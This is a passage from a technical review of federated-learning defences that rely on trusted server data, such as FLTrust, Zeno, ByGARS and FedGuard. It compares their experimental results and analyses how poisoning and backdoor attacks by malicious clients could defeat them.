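To imitate such a mismatch, Cao and colleagues drew a fixed fraction of the 100 reference examples, called the bias probability, from one class and spread the rest evenly over the other classes. A balanced set has a bias probability of 0.1 for CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, and 0.17 for HAR, which has six activities. The table shows the model's error under the adaptive attack with 20% malicious clients and without an attack.

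| Bias probability | CIFAR-10, no attack | CIFAR-10, adaptive attack | HAR, no attack | HAR, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.2 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.4 | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| 0.6 | 0.21 | 0.68 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| 0.8 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.07 | 0.48 |
| 1.0 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.48 | 0.48 |

FLTrust tolerates moderate bias on both datasets, then fails abruptly as the bias increases. On HAR it still works at a bias of 0.6, where the CIFAR-10 model is already close to useless under attack. Testing a system without an attack before deploying it can mislead the operator. On HAR, a bias of 0.8 raises the error from 0.04 to only 0.07 when all clients are honest, but six malicious clients out of 30 raise it to 0.48. On MNIST-0.5, the error at the same bias is 0.11 without an attack and 0.90 with one.

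The Krum attack can do more harm than the adaptive attack. On MNIST-0.1 with a bias of 0.6, the Krum attack raises the error to 0.89, while the adaptive attack raises it to 0.12. The search used in the adaptive attack therefore missed far more damaging updates, and the tolerances in the table may be too generous.

When every reference example belongs to one class, training can get stuck. A model that always predicts that class makes no mistakes on the reference data, so $g_0$ shrinks almost to zero. The rescaled client updates shrink with it, so honest clients can no longer correct the model, however many there are. The results fit this explanation. The reference images in the digit tests are all of class 1, and several attacks on MNIST-0.5 end with an error of 0.89. A model that labels every image "1" would have this error, since about 11% of the test images show that digit.

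A biased reference dataset helps the Scaling attack's backdoor much less. Its success rate stays at or below 0.06 in every case except HAR with a bias of 1.0, where it reaches 0.34. Some of the low rates are weak evidence that the defence works, though, because they come from models that have failed altogether.

Cao and colleagues ran all these bias tests with 20% malicious clients, and their tests with up to 95% malicious clients used balanced reference data. Their results do not show how much bias FLTrust tolerates when most clients are malicious, so the 90% they report for handwritten digits holds only for a well-matched reference dataset.

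Mouri and colleagues repeated the bias test on Purchase, a set of shopping records with 100 classes. They also used 100 reference examples and 20% malicious clients, which ran the stronger variant of their attack. They report the accuracy without an attack and the percentage points lost under attack. The last column is the first figure minus the second.

| Bias probability | Accuracy without attack (%) | Points lost under attack | Accuracy under attack (%) |
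|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 73.9 | 8.8 | 65.1 |
| 0.3 | 71.5 | 10.0 | 61.6 |
| 0.5 | 68.5 | 10.3 | 58.3 |
| 0.7 | 61.9 | 14.8 | 47.1 |
| 0.9 | 60.2 | 17.1 | 43.1 |

With 100 classes, a bias of 0.1 gives one class ten times its even share. The test therefore has no balanced starting point, although Mouri and colleagues describe the 0.1 setting as balanced.

Accuracy on Purchase declines gradually. Even at 0.9, when the server has only ten examples for the other 99 classes, the model classifies 43% of records correctly under attack. A likely reason is that Mouri and colleagues gave all clients data with the same distribution. Honest updates then agree on average, so it hardly matters which of them receive more weight, as long as their scores stay positive. The FLTrust results are consistent with this explanation. With a bias of 1.0 and no attack, the error is 0.34 on MNIST-0.1, where clients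 have similar data, and 0.80 on MNIST-0.5, where their data are skewed.

### Clients whose data differ from the reference

With skewed client data, the trust scores also determine whose data the model learns from. To estimate roughly how strong this effect can be, suppose there are ten classes and ten equal groups of honest clients. As in MNIST-0.5, half of each client's examples come from its group's main class, and the other half are spread evenly over the remaining nine. Suppose also that each class produces an update of the same length, at right angles to the others, and ignore sampling noise. A client's trust score is then the cosine similarity between its class proportions and the server's.

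The table shows how the scores change as the server's data become more biased towards one class. "Matching" clients are the 10% whose main class is the one overrepresented in the server's data. The last column adds an equal number of malicious clients, each with a score of 0.3.

| Bias probability | Score of matching clients | Score of other honest clients | Matching clients' share of honest weight | Malicious weight at 50% malicious clients |
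|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 10% | 33% |
| 0.4 | 0.99 | 0.36 | 23% | 41% |
| 0.6 | 0.99 | 0.23 | 32% | 49% |
| 0.8 | 0.97 | 0.15 | 41% | 56% |
| 1.0 | 0.95 | 0.11 | 50% | 61% |

Honest clients score only 0.60 even when the reference dataset is perfectly balanced, because no single client has balanced data. As the reference dataset becomes more biased, a tenth of the honest clients gain up to half of the honest clients' total weight. The malicious clients' weight almost doubles, although their scores do not change.

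This calculation assumes that updates for different classes are at right angles, so no honest client loses all its weight. In a real classifier, the updates often partly oppose each other, since training on "7" lowers the probability that the model gives to "1". In the extreme case, the updates for the ten classes would cancel exactly if averaged in equal proportions. If one class were overrepresented in the reference dataset, it would then determine the direction of $g_0$. Clients with data from that class would score 1. Honest clients with data from the other nine classes would have a cosine similarity of about −0.11 and a score of zero, so FLTrust would exclude 90% of the honest clients.

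This exclusion partly corrects itself. If training neglects a class, the model makes more mistakes on it, and the corresponding updates become longer. Even a few reference examples of that class then turn $g_0$ back towards the clients who hold it, but without any such examples this correction does not happen. This may explain why the error on MNIST-0.5 without an attack rises only to 0.11 at a bias of 0.8 but to 0.80 at 1.0.

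Rassou and Gonzalez try to avoid the problem by comparing clients only with reference data from similar clients. Their method, FoggyTrust, divides the clients into groups and gives each group an intermediate server, or fog node, with its own reference dataset. Each fog node combines its clients' updates using the FLTrust rule, and the central server averages the fog nodes' results without trust scores.

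The FoggyTrust experiment used 100 clients, 20% of them malicious, divided into ten groups that each had a different main class. Every fog node had 100 reference examples with the same class bias as its clients. The table shows the accuracy on CIFAR-10.

| Attack | FLTrust | FoggyTrust |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.533 | 0.540 |
| Label flipping | 0.528 | 0.500 |
| Krum attack | 0.321 | 0.484 |
| Trim attack | 0.326 | 0.517 |

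Rassou and Gonzalez attribute FLTrust's drop in accuracy from 0.53 to 0.32 to reference data that did not represent such different clients, so honest updates scored low and malicious ones got through. But Cao and colleagues used the same degree of skew, the same attacks and the same malicious share on CIFAR-10, and FLTrust's accuracy fell only from 0.82 to 0.80 at worst, so skew alone cannot explain the difference. The models in the newer tests were much weaker to begin with, which may have made them easier to disrupt.

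The comparison also favours FoggyTrust because its ten nodes hold 1,000 reference examples in total, while FLTrust has 100. In another test, on handwritten digits, Rassou and Gonzalez gave each node ten examples from a single set of 100. Without an attack, accuracy fell from 0.963 to 0.788, below the 0.952 that FLTrust reached with the same 100 examples in one place. They attribute the loss to slower convergence, which is plausible because a model soon fits ten images, and $g_0$ and every rescaled update then become very short. Testing FLTrust with 1,000 examples would show how much of FoggyTrust's gain on CIFAR-10 comes from the grouping.

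Small groups are also easier to take over. An attacker who controls all ten clients in one group has only 10% of all clients but determines that fog node's result. The node's rescaling still limits the length of the result, but the central server gives it a tenth of the weight. If clients can influence which group they join, for example by reporting a false location, the attacker can choose a group and concentrate its clients there.

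Rassou and Gonzalez also tested photographs from wildlife cameras in a semi-desert, a savanna and a grassland, with ten clients for each landscape and six malicious clients in total. Under the Trim attack, FLTrust's accuracy fell from 0.638 to 0.430 and FoggyTrust's from 0.646 to 0.603. Plain FedAvg did better than both, with and without attacks. Images from the same landscape still differ by weather, time of day and camera position, and Rassou and Gonzalez suggest that the drawbacks of scoring clients may outweigh the benefits on such data. However, the runs lasted only 200 rounds and neither attack targets FedAvg, so a stronger attack could still ruin the FedAvg model.

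*Secure and Fault Tolerant Decentralized Learning* (2020) describes an older design, DiverseFL, that gives every client its own reference. Each client shares a small representative sample of its data once, before training begins. The sample goes to a trusted execution environment, a protected part of the server's hardware that keeps it private. In each round, this environment computes a guiding update from the client's sample and compares it with the update the client sends. In the calculation above, having its own reference would raise an honest client's score from 0.60 to 1, however unusual its data.

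This approach is vulnerable because the clients supply the reference data themselves. If an attacker takes over a client after it has shared an honest sample, the guiding update can expose the change, no matter how many other clients are malicious. But a client that is malicious from the start can share a sample with false labels, and its guiding update will agree with its harmful updates. DiverseFL targets faults that arise during training. If most clients were fake, the server would also have to check the samples, and for skewed data it may not know what a genuine sample looks like.

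### Poisoned reference data

Cao and colleagues acknowledge that FLTrust may not withstand a poisoned reference dataset. They say this could happen if the operator collects the data from the internet or an insider tampers with them. They recommend that employees create and label the examples, but they do not measure how many bad examples FLTrust can tolerate.

A simple case gives an idea of the number. Suppose a model chooses between two labels for a group of similar images, and a fraction $\varphi$ of the reference labels are wrong. Let $P$ be the probability that the model gives to the correct label. With the standard logarithmic loss, a correctly labelled image pushes the model's raw score for the correct label up by an amount proportional to $1-P$, and a wrongly labelled image pushes it down in proportion to $P$. The average push is

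$$(1-\varphi)(1-P) - \varphi P = 1 - P - \varphi$$

So $g_0$ changes direction once $P$ exceeds $1-\varphi$. If 5 of 100 labels are wrong, this happens when the model is more than 95% confident in the correct answers. Honest clients keep pushing confidence up, so their updates point away from $g_0$ and score zero. Malicious clients that push confidence down score above zero and receive all the weight, until confidence drops below 95% again. A few random errors therefore matter most late in training, when the model already fits the correct examples well and those examples produce only short updates.

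Errors concentrated in one class are more dangerous than scattered ones. A balanced set of 100 images has ten of each digit. If an insider relabels six of the "7"s as "1"s, the model fits the reference data best when it classifies 7s as 1s. Malicious clients that relabel their own 7s in the same way then agree with $g_0$ about 7s, and honest clients disagree. Employees can check a set this small carefully, but each image they get wrong has a large effect.

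FLTrust has some protection against a poisoned reference dataset because it leaves $g_0$ out of the average. The poisoned data changes the weights and lengths of the client updates, but it cannot introduce a false label or a backdoor unless some client sends a matching update. If almost all clients are honest, their correctly labelled 7s may still prevail. If most clients are malicious, the poisoned reference gives more weight to malicious updates, which already outnumber the honest ones. Cao and Lai's filter lacks this protection because its server averages its own gradient with those it accepts.

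### Synthetic reference data

An operator with too few real examples could generate more. *GuardFed* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) does this for tables of personal records. The model predicts whether someone will reoffend (the COMPAS dataset) or how much they earn (the Adult dataset). The server holds 1% of the original training data and generates records equal to another 4%.

The generator replaces each value in a column with its rank, then converts the ranks to normally distributed values and estimates how the columns vary together. It draws new records from the multivariate normal distribution and converts each value back to its column's original scale. This method, a Gaussian copula, gives each column nearly the same distribution as in the real sample and roughly preserves the relations between pairs of columns.

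GuardFed's trust score is FLTrust's clipped cosine similarity, reduced for clients whose models treat groups such as men and women differently. The server averages all updates that score above a threshold. When Li and colleagues increased the server's data from 1% to 10% of the size of the original dataset, accuracy and fairness improved. On the Adult dataset, with skewed client data and 20% attackers, the share of actual positive cases that the model recognised differed between the sexes by about 0.07 with 4% server data and about 0.01 with 10%.

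These gains have a limit, because the generator is trained only on the real sample. If high earners are overrepresented in that 1%, they will be in the synthetic records too, and the generator also copies false labels. Adding synthetic records reduces the random variation introduced by the generator, but not the sampling error in the original records. It can still help by making it harder for the server's model to memorise a few real people. Li and colleagues did not compare synthetic records with an equal number of real ones, so it is unclear how useful a synthetic record is relative to a real one.

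Li and colleagues also raised the share of attackers to 50%. Some attackers falsified the sex or race in their records, while the others altered their updates to reduce accuracy. GuardFed's accuracy varied by less than 1.5 percentage points on both datasets. On Adult, this is a larger change than it seems, because GuardFed is only about 5 points more accurate than undefended FedAvg under the same combined attack (almost 83% versus about 78%). Li and colleagues did not test a malicious majority, and they leave images to future work, which would require a different kind of generator on the server.

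## Other ways to use trusted data

FLTrust and Cao and Lai's filter both compare each client's update with a reference update. FoggyTrust and DiverseFL do the same and differ only in whose data produce the reference. In other defences, the server tests each client's model on the trusted data, keeps a long-term record of each client, trains on the trusted data, or has the clients train on them and checks the result. Most of these designs worked in tests with more malicious than honest clients. However, none of those tests included an attack designed to defeat the defence being tested, and in theory simple attacks defeat some of the rules.

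### Ranking updates by how much they lower the loss

Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2019), in *Zeno*, have the server try out every update before it accepts any. (This is a different Xie from the one behind the multi-round attack on FLTrust.) Once all updates have arrived, the server draws a few examples and measures the model's loss on them, $F_r$. Each update then receives the score

$$s_i = F_r(w) - F_r(w + \alpha g_i) - \rho\,\|g_i\|^2$$

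The first two terms give the drop in loss that the update would cause on its own. The last term penalises large updates, because honest updates can more easily cancel a small harmful change. The server discards the $b$ updates with the lowest scores and takes a plain average of the rest.

For a small step, the drop in loss is roughly $\alpha\, g_i \cdot g_0$, where $g_0$ is the reference update computed from the same few examples, so Zeno ranks updates of equal length almost exactly as FLTrust's cosine similarity would. The two rules differ more for long updates, because Zeno also detects an update that starts in a good direction but overshoots.

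Xie and colleagues describe Zeno as tolerating any number of faulty clients as long as one is honest. But the server has to choose $b$, which must be at least the number of faulty clients, $f$. If 12 of 20 clients are faulty and the server sets $b = 8$, it averages 12 updates. At most 8 of these can be honest, so at least 4 are malicious. Zeno doesn't limit their length, so they can move the model anywhere.

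A cautious server could set $b = n - 1$ and use only the best update, but this is costly. The convergence bound contains the error term

$$\frac{2\,(b-f+1)(n-f)}{(n-b)^2}\,V$$

where $V$ is the variance of an honest gradient. With 12 faulty clients out of 20, the term is $0.25V$ for $b = 12$, about $2.6V$ for $b = 15$ and $128V$ for $b = 19$. Zeno can do without an estimate of the malicious share only if it gives up most of the benefit of averaging.

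The experiments used CIFAR-10 and 20 clients, of which 8 or 12 were faulty. The faulty clients either flipped their labels, as in the FLTrust tests, or all sent copies of the same sign-reversed gradient. With 12 faulty clients (60%), Zeno was the only rule that converged in every experiment. The mean, the median and Krum each failed to converge in at least one. The server scored each update on only four images. Neither attack made the gradients longer or adapted to the scoring.

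Xie and colleagues wrongly claim that the convergence rate doesn't depend on how noisy the scores are, and that a single example is therefore enough in theory. Their proof treats the scoring examples as independent of the selected updates, but the server used those examples to select them.

A model with one parameter shows the effect. Let the loss on an example $z$ be $\tfrac12(w-z)^2$, where $z$ is equally often 10 and −10. The best parameter is then 0, and the model starts at 1. One honest client has plenty of data and would move it to 0.9, and one malicious client would move it to 6. If the server draws the example 10, the malicious update gives a much lower loss, so the server applies it. This happens half the time, so the average of $\tfrac12 w^2$, the part of the true loss that depends on $w$, rises from 0.5 to about 9.2, whereas according to the theorem it should fall slightly. More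 scoring examples make such mistakes rarer, so the size of the reference dataset matters here as it does for FLTrust.

Zeno also relies on the server having plenty of trusted data. The server draws new examples from the true distribution in every round, and in the version for skewed client data it has access to the whole training set. This is reasonable in volunteer computing, where clients contribute processing power, but a server in federated learning doesn't have such access.

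### Clustering clients by loss

*Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering* (Kritharakis, Jakovetic and colleagues, 2025) removes the need to choose $b$. The server uses its reference dataset to compute the loss $F_0$ of each client's model. It then groups the losses into two clusters, with the lowest and highest losses as the initial centres, and averages only the models in the low-loss cluster.

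They claim that the method needs only an honest server and one honest client. The argument starts from the assumption that the loss on the reference data differs from the true loss $F$ by at most $\delta$ for every possible model. If the server selects only the model with the lowest reference loss, the new model $w'$ satisfies

$$F(w') \le \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{i \in H} F(w_i) + 2\delta$$

where $H$ is the set of honest clients and $w_i$ is the model of client $i$. The selected model has a reference loss no higher than the honest average, whoever sent it. Switching from true loss to reference loss and back adds $\delta$ each time. If honest models have an average loss of 0.50 and $\delta$ is 0.05, the new model's loss is at most 0.60.

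The error can build up over many rounds. If honest training removes 10% of the excess loss per round, the bound settles at $2\delta/0.1 = 20\delta$. Even for one fixed model, the average loss over $|D_0|$ random examples typically misses the true loss by an amount proportional to $1/\sqrt{|D_0|}$, so ten times as much reference data reduces $\delta$ only about threefold. Kritharakis and colleagues state that $\delta$ shrinks in proportion to $1/|D_0|$, which is too optimistic.

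More seriously, the bound covers a server that selects one model, while the algorithm averages a whole cluster. Kritharakis and colleagues omit the full proof, and the clustering step is easy to exploit. If five honest models have a loss of 0.3 and four malicious ones have a loss of 2.3, about the same as random guessing among ten classes, clustering would separate the two groups. But if a fifth malicious client sends a model with a loss of 1,000, that model forms the high-loss cluster by itself, and the server averages the other nine, including the four malicious ones.

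Averaging models with low losses can also produce a model with a high loss. For example, if a network multiplies its input by two parameters and the correct output equals the input, then (1, 1) and (−1, −1) are both perfect models, but their average, (0, 0), always outputs zero. Larger networks have the same weakness, because reordering the units in a hidden layer doesn't change a network's outputs. A malicious client could train honestly, reorder its units and send a model that has a normal loss but does damage when averaged with the others. Zeno's penalty for long updates would help against this, but loss clustering has no such penalty.

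In the experiments, 5 of 10 clients were malicious from round 15 of 50 onwards. All clients' data had the same distribution. The table compares the accuracy, in per cent, with that of MultiKrum, which was given the correct number of malicious clients.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, clustering | CIFAR-10, MultiKrum | Fashion-MNIST, clustering | Fashion-MNIST, MultiKrum | MNIST, clustering | MNIST, MultiKrum |
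|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.0 | 66.6 | 88.9 | 89.1 | 98.5 | 98.5 |
| Label flipping | 64.9 | 65.1 | 88.7 | 43.1 | 98.4 | 49.8 |
| Sign flipping | 65.5 | 65.5 | 88.9 | 88.8 | 98.4 | 98.3 |
| Random noise | 64.9 | 65.4 | 88.9 | 88.7 | 98.3 | 98.3 |

Loss clustering clearly beats MultiKrum only against label flipping on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. In those tests, the malicious updates resembled one another more than the honest ones did, which caused errors in MultiKrum but not in a rule that measures loss. The reference data came from the standard test sets, which leaves roughly 4,000 to 5,000 images for the server, about as many as each client had. A server with that much data could train a fairly good model alone, but the comparison doesn't include such a model as a baseline.

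The same group addresses some of these problems in a follow-up, *FedGreed* (Kritharakis, Makris and colleagues, 2025). They note that loss clustering has a guarantee only if the server knows a minimum number of honest clients. In FedGreed, the server sorts the models by reference loss and starts with the best one. It adds the next model to the average only if this lowers the average's reference loss, and stops at the first model that does not.

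FedGreed's result never has a higher reference loss than the best individual model, no matter how many clients are malicious. The server would reject the average of (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and a client with a loss of 1,000 would have no effect on the others. A malicious client can still stop the averaging early by sending a reordered copy of a good model, so that the server uses few of the honest models. Kritharakis and colleagues tested FedGreed with skewed client data and up to 80% malicious clients, who flipped labels or added random noise.

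All three rules have trouble with backdoors. A backdoored model can have a very low loss on clean reference data, especially if the attacker pools the data of several clients to train it. Under FedGreed, such a model could rank first and, if no other model improves the average, replace the global model. FLTrust would at least divide the weight among all clients with positive scores. The tests of Zeno, loss clustering and FedGreed did not include a backdoor attack.

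### Learning each client's reputation

FLTrust and the loss-based rules judge every round afresh. Regatti, Chen and Gupta (2020), in *ByGARS*, give each client a reputation that carries over from one round to the next and can become negative. In the simpler of their two algorithms, ByGARS++, client $i$ sends a gradient $h_i$, and the server computes a reference gradient $h_0$ on its own data. The server then updates the model and the reputations $q_i$:

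$$w \leftarrow w - \alpha \sum_{i=1}^{n} q_i h_i, \qquad q_i \leftarrow (1-\eta)\,q_i + \eta\; h_i \cdot h_0$$

All reputations start at zero. A client's reputation becomes positive if its gradients usually agree with the reference and negative if they usually point the opposite way. The rate $\eta$ sets how quickly reputations change.

The other algorithm, ByGARS, uses more computation. The server updates a trial copy of the model using the current reputations, computes the gradient of the reference loss on that copy, and adjusts the reputations to lower the loss. It repeats this three times before changing the real model.

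Negative reputations let the server learn from some attackers. If the true gradient is (2, 0), an honest client sends (2, 0) and a sign-flipping client sends (−2, 0). Their inner products with an accurate reference are 4 and −4. If the server uses these as reputations, both clients contribute (8, 0), because 4 × (2, 0) = −4 × (−2, 0) = (8, 0). Negative scores ruined FLTrust when Cao and colleagues removed the clipping, but there they also reduced the sum of scores that the server divides by, and ByGARS doesn't divide by the sum of the reputations.

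The experiments used eight clients and 250 reference examples. When all eight clients flipped the signs of their gradients, both algorithms did about as well on CIFAR-10 as without an attack. Both also learned in another test, where one honest client faced seven attackers: two sign-flippers, one client that multiplied its gradient by a random and mostly negative number, two label-flippers, one that sent random noise and one that sent a constant vector.

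That test was easier than it looks from the number of malicious clients. The two sign-flippers and the client with the random multiplier sent real gradients that were mostly reversed, so the server could use them once it had learned their signs. In effect, it had four informative clients out of eight, whereas a rule that rejects malicious updates would have had only one.

This approach can fail against the "A Little Is Enough" (LIE) attack, in which malicious clients send the average honest gradient with a small shift, chosen to harm training without standing out. With four of eight clients running LIE, ByGARS lost some accuracy and ByGARS++ failed on both MNIST and CIFAR-10, although the defence can survive a different attack even when all clients are malicious. Regatti and colleagues leave this problem to future work.

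The convergence proof for ByGARS++ covers only strongly convex losses and clients that multiply their true gradient by a random number whose distribution never changes. Under these conditions the model converges to the true optimum, which is a stronger result than the bounds for FLTrust and the distance filter. The proof does not cover LIE, label flipping, constant vectors or any attacker who changes behaviour.

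Such a change would exploit how slowly the reputations adjust. In the experiments with ByGARS++, $\eta$ started at 0.001 and then decreased. Suppose that a client behaves honestly until its reputation has settled, and then reverses its gradients. Even if $\eta$ stays at 0.001, the reputation needs about 690 rounds to fall to zero, because $0.999^{690} \approx 0.5$. Until then, the server multiplies the reversed gradients by a positive number. If seven of eight clients switch together, the updates move the model in the wrong direction during most of that time. A larger $\eta$ would shorten the delay but make the reputations noisier. Regatti and colleagues did not test clients that switch.

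### Training on the server's data as well

In FLTrust, the server never applies its own update to the model. Mai, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Robustness of Federated Learning via Server Learning*, use trusted data both to filter the clients and to train the model. Each round has five steps:

1. The server sends the model to 20 randomly chosen clients, which train it and return their updates.
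2. It scores each update by $g_i \cdot g_0 - \rho\|g_i\|^2$, an approximation of Zeno's score, and discards the lower half.
3. It takes the geometric median of the remaining updates, the vector with the smallest total distance to all of them.
4. It shortens the result if it is longer than a fixed limit.
5. It trains the new model for a few steps on its own data, again with a limit on the change.

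This study deliberately used poor trusted data. For EMNIST, a set of handwritten letters and digits, the server had 900 synthetic images in a cursive computer font. For CIFAR-10, it had 900 photographs from another collection, which lacked one of the ten classes. Models trained on these images alone reached at most about 22% accuracy on either task.

The table shows accuracy, in per cent, when client data was strongly skewed and 60% of clients were malicious. Half of the malicious clients flipped the signs of their updates, and the other half shifted their labels by one class. In the last two columns, the server's own training had a weight of 0.1.

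| Dataset | No filter, no server training | Filter only | Server training only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMNIST | 4.8 | 2.2 | 7.8 | 77.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 11.8 | 11.8 | 12.6 | 44.6 |

Neither measure helps much by itself, but together they recover most of the lost accuracy on EMNIST and a good part of it on CIFAR-10. Without malicious clients, accuracy was 85.0% on EMNIST and 71.4% on CIFAR-10. The combination does far better than the 22% accuracy achieved with the server's data alone.

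The filter explains some of the benefit, because it can turn a malicious majority into a minority. If the malicious share $p$ is above one half and the filter works perfectly, the half of the updates it removes are all malicious. The remaining malicious clients make up $p - \tfrac12$ of all chosen clients, and the honest ones make up $1 - p$. As long as $p$ is below 75%, the remaining clients have the honest majority that the geometric median requires.

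Random selection makes this margin less secure. With 20 clients per round and 60% of all clients malicious, about one round in eight includes 15 or more malicious clients, and even a perfect filter then leaves no honest majority. At 70%, the highest share Mai and colleagues tested, this happens in about four rounds out of ten. In those rounds, the length limit and the server's own training have to contain the damage.

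The method discards a fixed fraction of updates, which amounts to a guess about the share of malicious clients, even though that share isn't an input. Discarding half leaves some malicious updates in when 80% of clients are malicious, and removes useful updates when all clients are honest. Without an attack, the filter alone lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 71.4% to 67.4%. Mai and colleagues suggest that a server could estimate the malicious share and adjust the filter.

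They also tested a filter that rejects every update with a negative cosine similarity to $g_0$, as FLTrust does. On EMNIST with milder skew and no attack, accuracy fell from 85% to 68% when they raised the weight of the server's training from 0.1 to 0.5. With 30% malicious clients, the same increase lowered accuracy from 84% to 35%. The model had settled near a minimum of the server's loss, after which the server rejected the clients' updates and learning stopped. The same problem limits FLTrust's guarantee near the minimum of the reference loss. Discarding a fixed fraction of the updates avoids this problem because the server always accepts some.

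Mai and colleagues call their algorithm heuristic and leave a theoretical analysis to future work. The malicious clients in their tests neither coordinate nor adapt to the filter, and all of them try to lower the model's ordinary accuracy.

### Probing clients with known examples

In *FedGuard* (Jiang, Shen and colleagues, 2025), clients train on trusted data, and the server checks whether they did so properly. The method adapts an idea from membership inference, a privacy attack that guesses whether a model saw a given example during training. Models are usually more confident about examples they trained on, and tampering with a model tends to reduce this confidence.

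Before federated training begins, the server collects a small set of clean seed examples and copies each one 100 times. It trains 100 "shadow" models on these copies. Some imitate honest clients, and others imitate malicious clients that use known attacks. One honest shadow model becomes the reference. The server then measures how far every other model's answers differ from the reference on the $N$ examples:

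$$\text{MSE} = \frac{1}{NL}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\|C_j - C_j^{\text{ref}}\|^2, \qquad \text{TCD} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\bigl|C_j[l_j] - C_j^{\text{ref}}[l_j]\bigr|$$

The list $C_j$ contains the probabilities that a model gives to the $L$ classes for the $j$-th example, and $C_j[l_j]$ is the probability of the correct class. A support vector machine, a standard classification method, learns from the shadow models which pairs of values indicate an attack.

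Suppose the reference gives one example the probabilities (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) across three classes. An honest model with (0.95, 0.03, 0.02) has an MSE of about 0.0005 and a TCD of 0.03. A tampered model with (0.40, 0.35, 0.25) has an MSE of 0.17 and a TCD of 0.58, so the two models are easy to separate.

During federated training, every client receives the seed examples, copies them in the same way and trains on them together with its own data. The server computes the two values for each returned model, rejects the models that the classifier labels malicious and averages the rest. If the classifier labels every model malicious, the server keeps the one with the lowest MSE.

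The main tests had 30 clients, 27 of them malicious. The attackers used seven methods at once: label flipping, a backdoor, sign flipping, random parameters, flipped bits, small random noise and shrunken parameters. The table gives accuracy in per cent. GTSRB contains photographs of 43 types of German traffic signs.

| Dataset and client data | FedAvg, no attack | FedGuard | FLTrust | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
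| MNIST, same distribution | 98.6 | 96.2 | 26.2 | 75.7 |
| MNIST, skewed | 97.3 | 92.9 | 27.4 | 64.0 |
| Fashion-MNIST, same distribution | 90.0 | 87.9 | 23.6 | 63.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST, skewed | 85.9 | 84.3 | 46.6 | 56.1 |
| GTSRB, same distribution | 99.9 | 97.8 | 3.3 | 0.4 |
| GTSRB, skewed | 99.2 | 87.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The comparison is unfair to FLTrust, which had to use a reference dataset the same size as the seed set. The seed set contained 0.01% of each dataset, or about seven images of digits and five of traffic signs, and five images cannot represent 43 types of signs. The result does show that FedGuard can work with far less trusted data than FLTrust, at least against these attacks.

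The median's results suggest that the attacks were weak. A coordinated group with 90% of the clients controls the median completely, yet the median reached 75.7% on MNIST. Jiang and colleagues' "Krum attack" only halves a client's parameters and is much cruder than the attack of the same name in the FLTrust tests. Seven uncoordinated methods may also do less harm than one method used by all 27 malicious clients.

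In a smaller test on MNIST, one honest client faced seven malicious ones, each using a different attack, for ten rounds. FedGuard never accepted a malicious model and reached 84.8% accuracy. A rule that kept the update with the lowest loss on the same few trusted images accepted a malicious model five times and ended at 9.5%. If a defence only accepts or rejects updates, without limiting their length, a few wrong acceptances can ruin the model's accuracy.

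The 84.8% accuracy is hard to reconcile with the description of this test. Jiang and colleagues say they divided each digit's images among the clients using a setting that typically gives one client nearly all of them. The only honest client should then have had images of only one or two digits, and the roughly seven seed images could add little. But a model needs to recognise at least nine of the ten digits to reach 84.8%. The client data were probably less skewed than described, in which case the results for skewed data provide little evidence about extreme skew.

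FedGuard's greatest weakness is that malicious clients know the probe, because the method only works if clients train on it. An attacker can train on the seed images with the correct labels and use false labels or a backdoor for everything else. A neural network easily memorises seven images, so the malicious model would answer all of them correctly and confidently, and both measures would stay low. Copying the images 100 times doesn't help, since the server still tests the model on only seven different inputs.

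FLTrust's server can at least try to keep its reference data secret. A FedGuard server could keep a second set of examples secret, but honest clients would not have trained on them, so the test would become an ordinary check of loss or accuracy. Jiang and colleagues did not test an attacker who deliberately passes the probe.

The classifier's training data are another weak point. The classifier is trained on seven simulated attacks, and Jiang and colleagues report no test in which they left one out of training and then used it against the system. Such a test would show whether the classifier can detect tampering in general or only these methods. Honest clients could also differ from the classifier's training examples. The honest shadow models were trained only on the seed images, whereas real clients also train on their own data, which may make their outputs differ more from the reference.

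### Comparing the designs

The table lists the largest malicious share in each design's own tests, whether or not the defence held up there under every attack.

| Defence | What the server measures | Weights or rejects | Needs to know the malicious share | Largest share tested | Adaptive attack tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLTrust | Direction of the update | Weights, with zero for opposing updates | No | 95% | Yes |
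| Zeno | Drop in loss, less a penalty for length | Rejects a fixed number | Yes, an upper bound | 60% | No |
| Loss clustering | Loss of each client's model | Rejects the high-loss cluster | Not to run, but for its guarantee | 50% | No |
| FedGreed | Loss of each model and of their average | Rejects models that don't improve the average | No | 80% | No |
| ByGARS | Agreement with the reference gradient over many rounds | Weights, including negative ones | No | 100% | No |
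| Server learning | Approximate drop in loss | Rejects half, then takes the geometric median | Roughly, through the fixed fraction | 70% | No |
| FedGuard | Confidence on examples the clients know | Rejects | No | 90% | No |

These shares can't be used to rank the defences. ByGARS has the highest because it can reverse the gradients of sign-flipping clients, but its simpler version fails against LIE at 50%. Loss clustering has the lowest because its designers tested it at only one share. The amount of trusted data also varies, from about five images for FedGuard on traffic signs to several thousand for loss clustering, while Zeno's server can draw new examples in every round.

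FLTrust's results depend heavily on the setup. With 90% malicious clients, its error on handwritten digits stayed close to that of FedAvg without an attack in tests by Cao and colleagues, where it had 100 reference images. In the FedGuard tests, where it had about seven, its error was more than 70%.

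## Conditions for using these defences in practice

A reference dataset takes effort to collect, and the server normally has to inspect every client's update to score it against that data. Whether the defence is worthwhile depends on how easily an attacker can gain a large share of the clients. Taking over a quarter of the phones that run a popular keyboard app would cost billions of dollars, while outnumbering the clients of a small service with open registration might cost very little.

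### Hijacked devices

*Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) argues that researchers test shares of malicious clients that no attacker could reach in a large service. Google's Android keyboard has about a billion installations, so a 25% share would mean 250 million phones. At the paper's estimate of about $25 per device, buying that many would cost over $6 billion. An attacker could instead rent or build a network of hijacked phones, but would have to evade anti-malware software and Android's integrity checks, and keep the malicious code working as the app changes. Anyone with that much access could earn more from bank fraud or ransomware.

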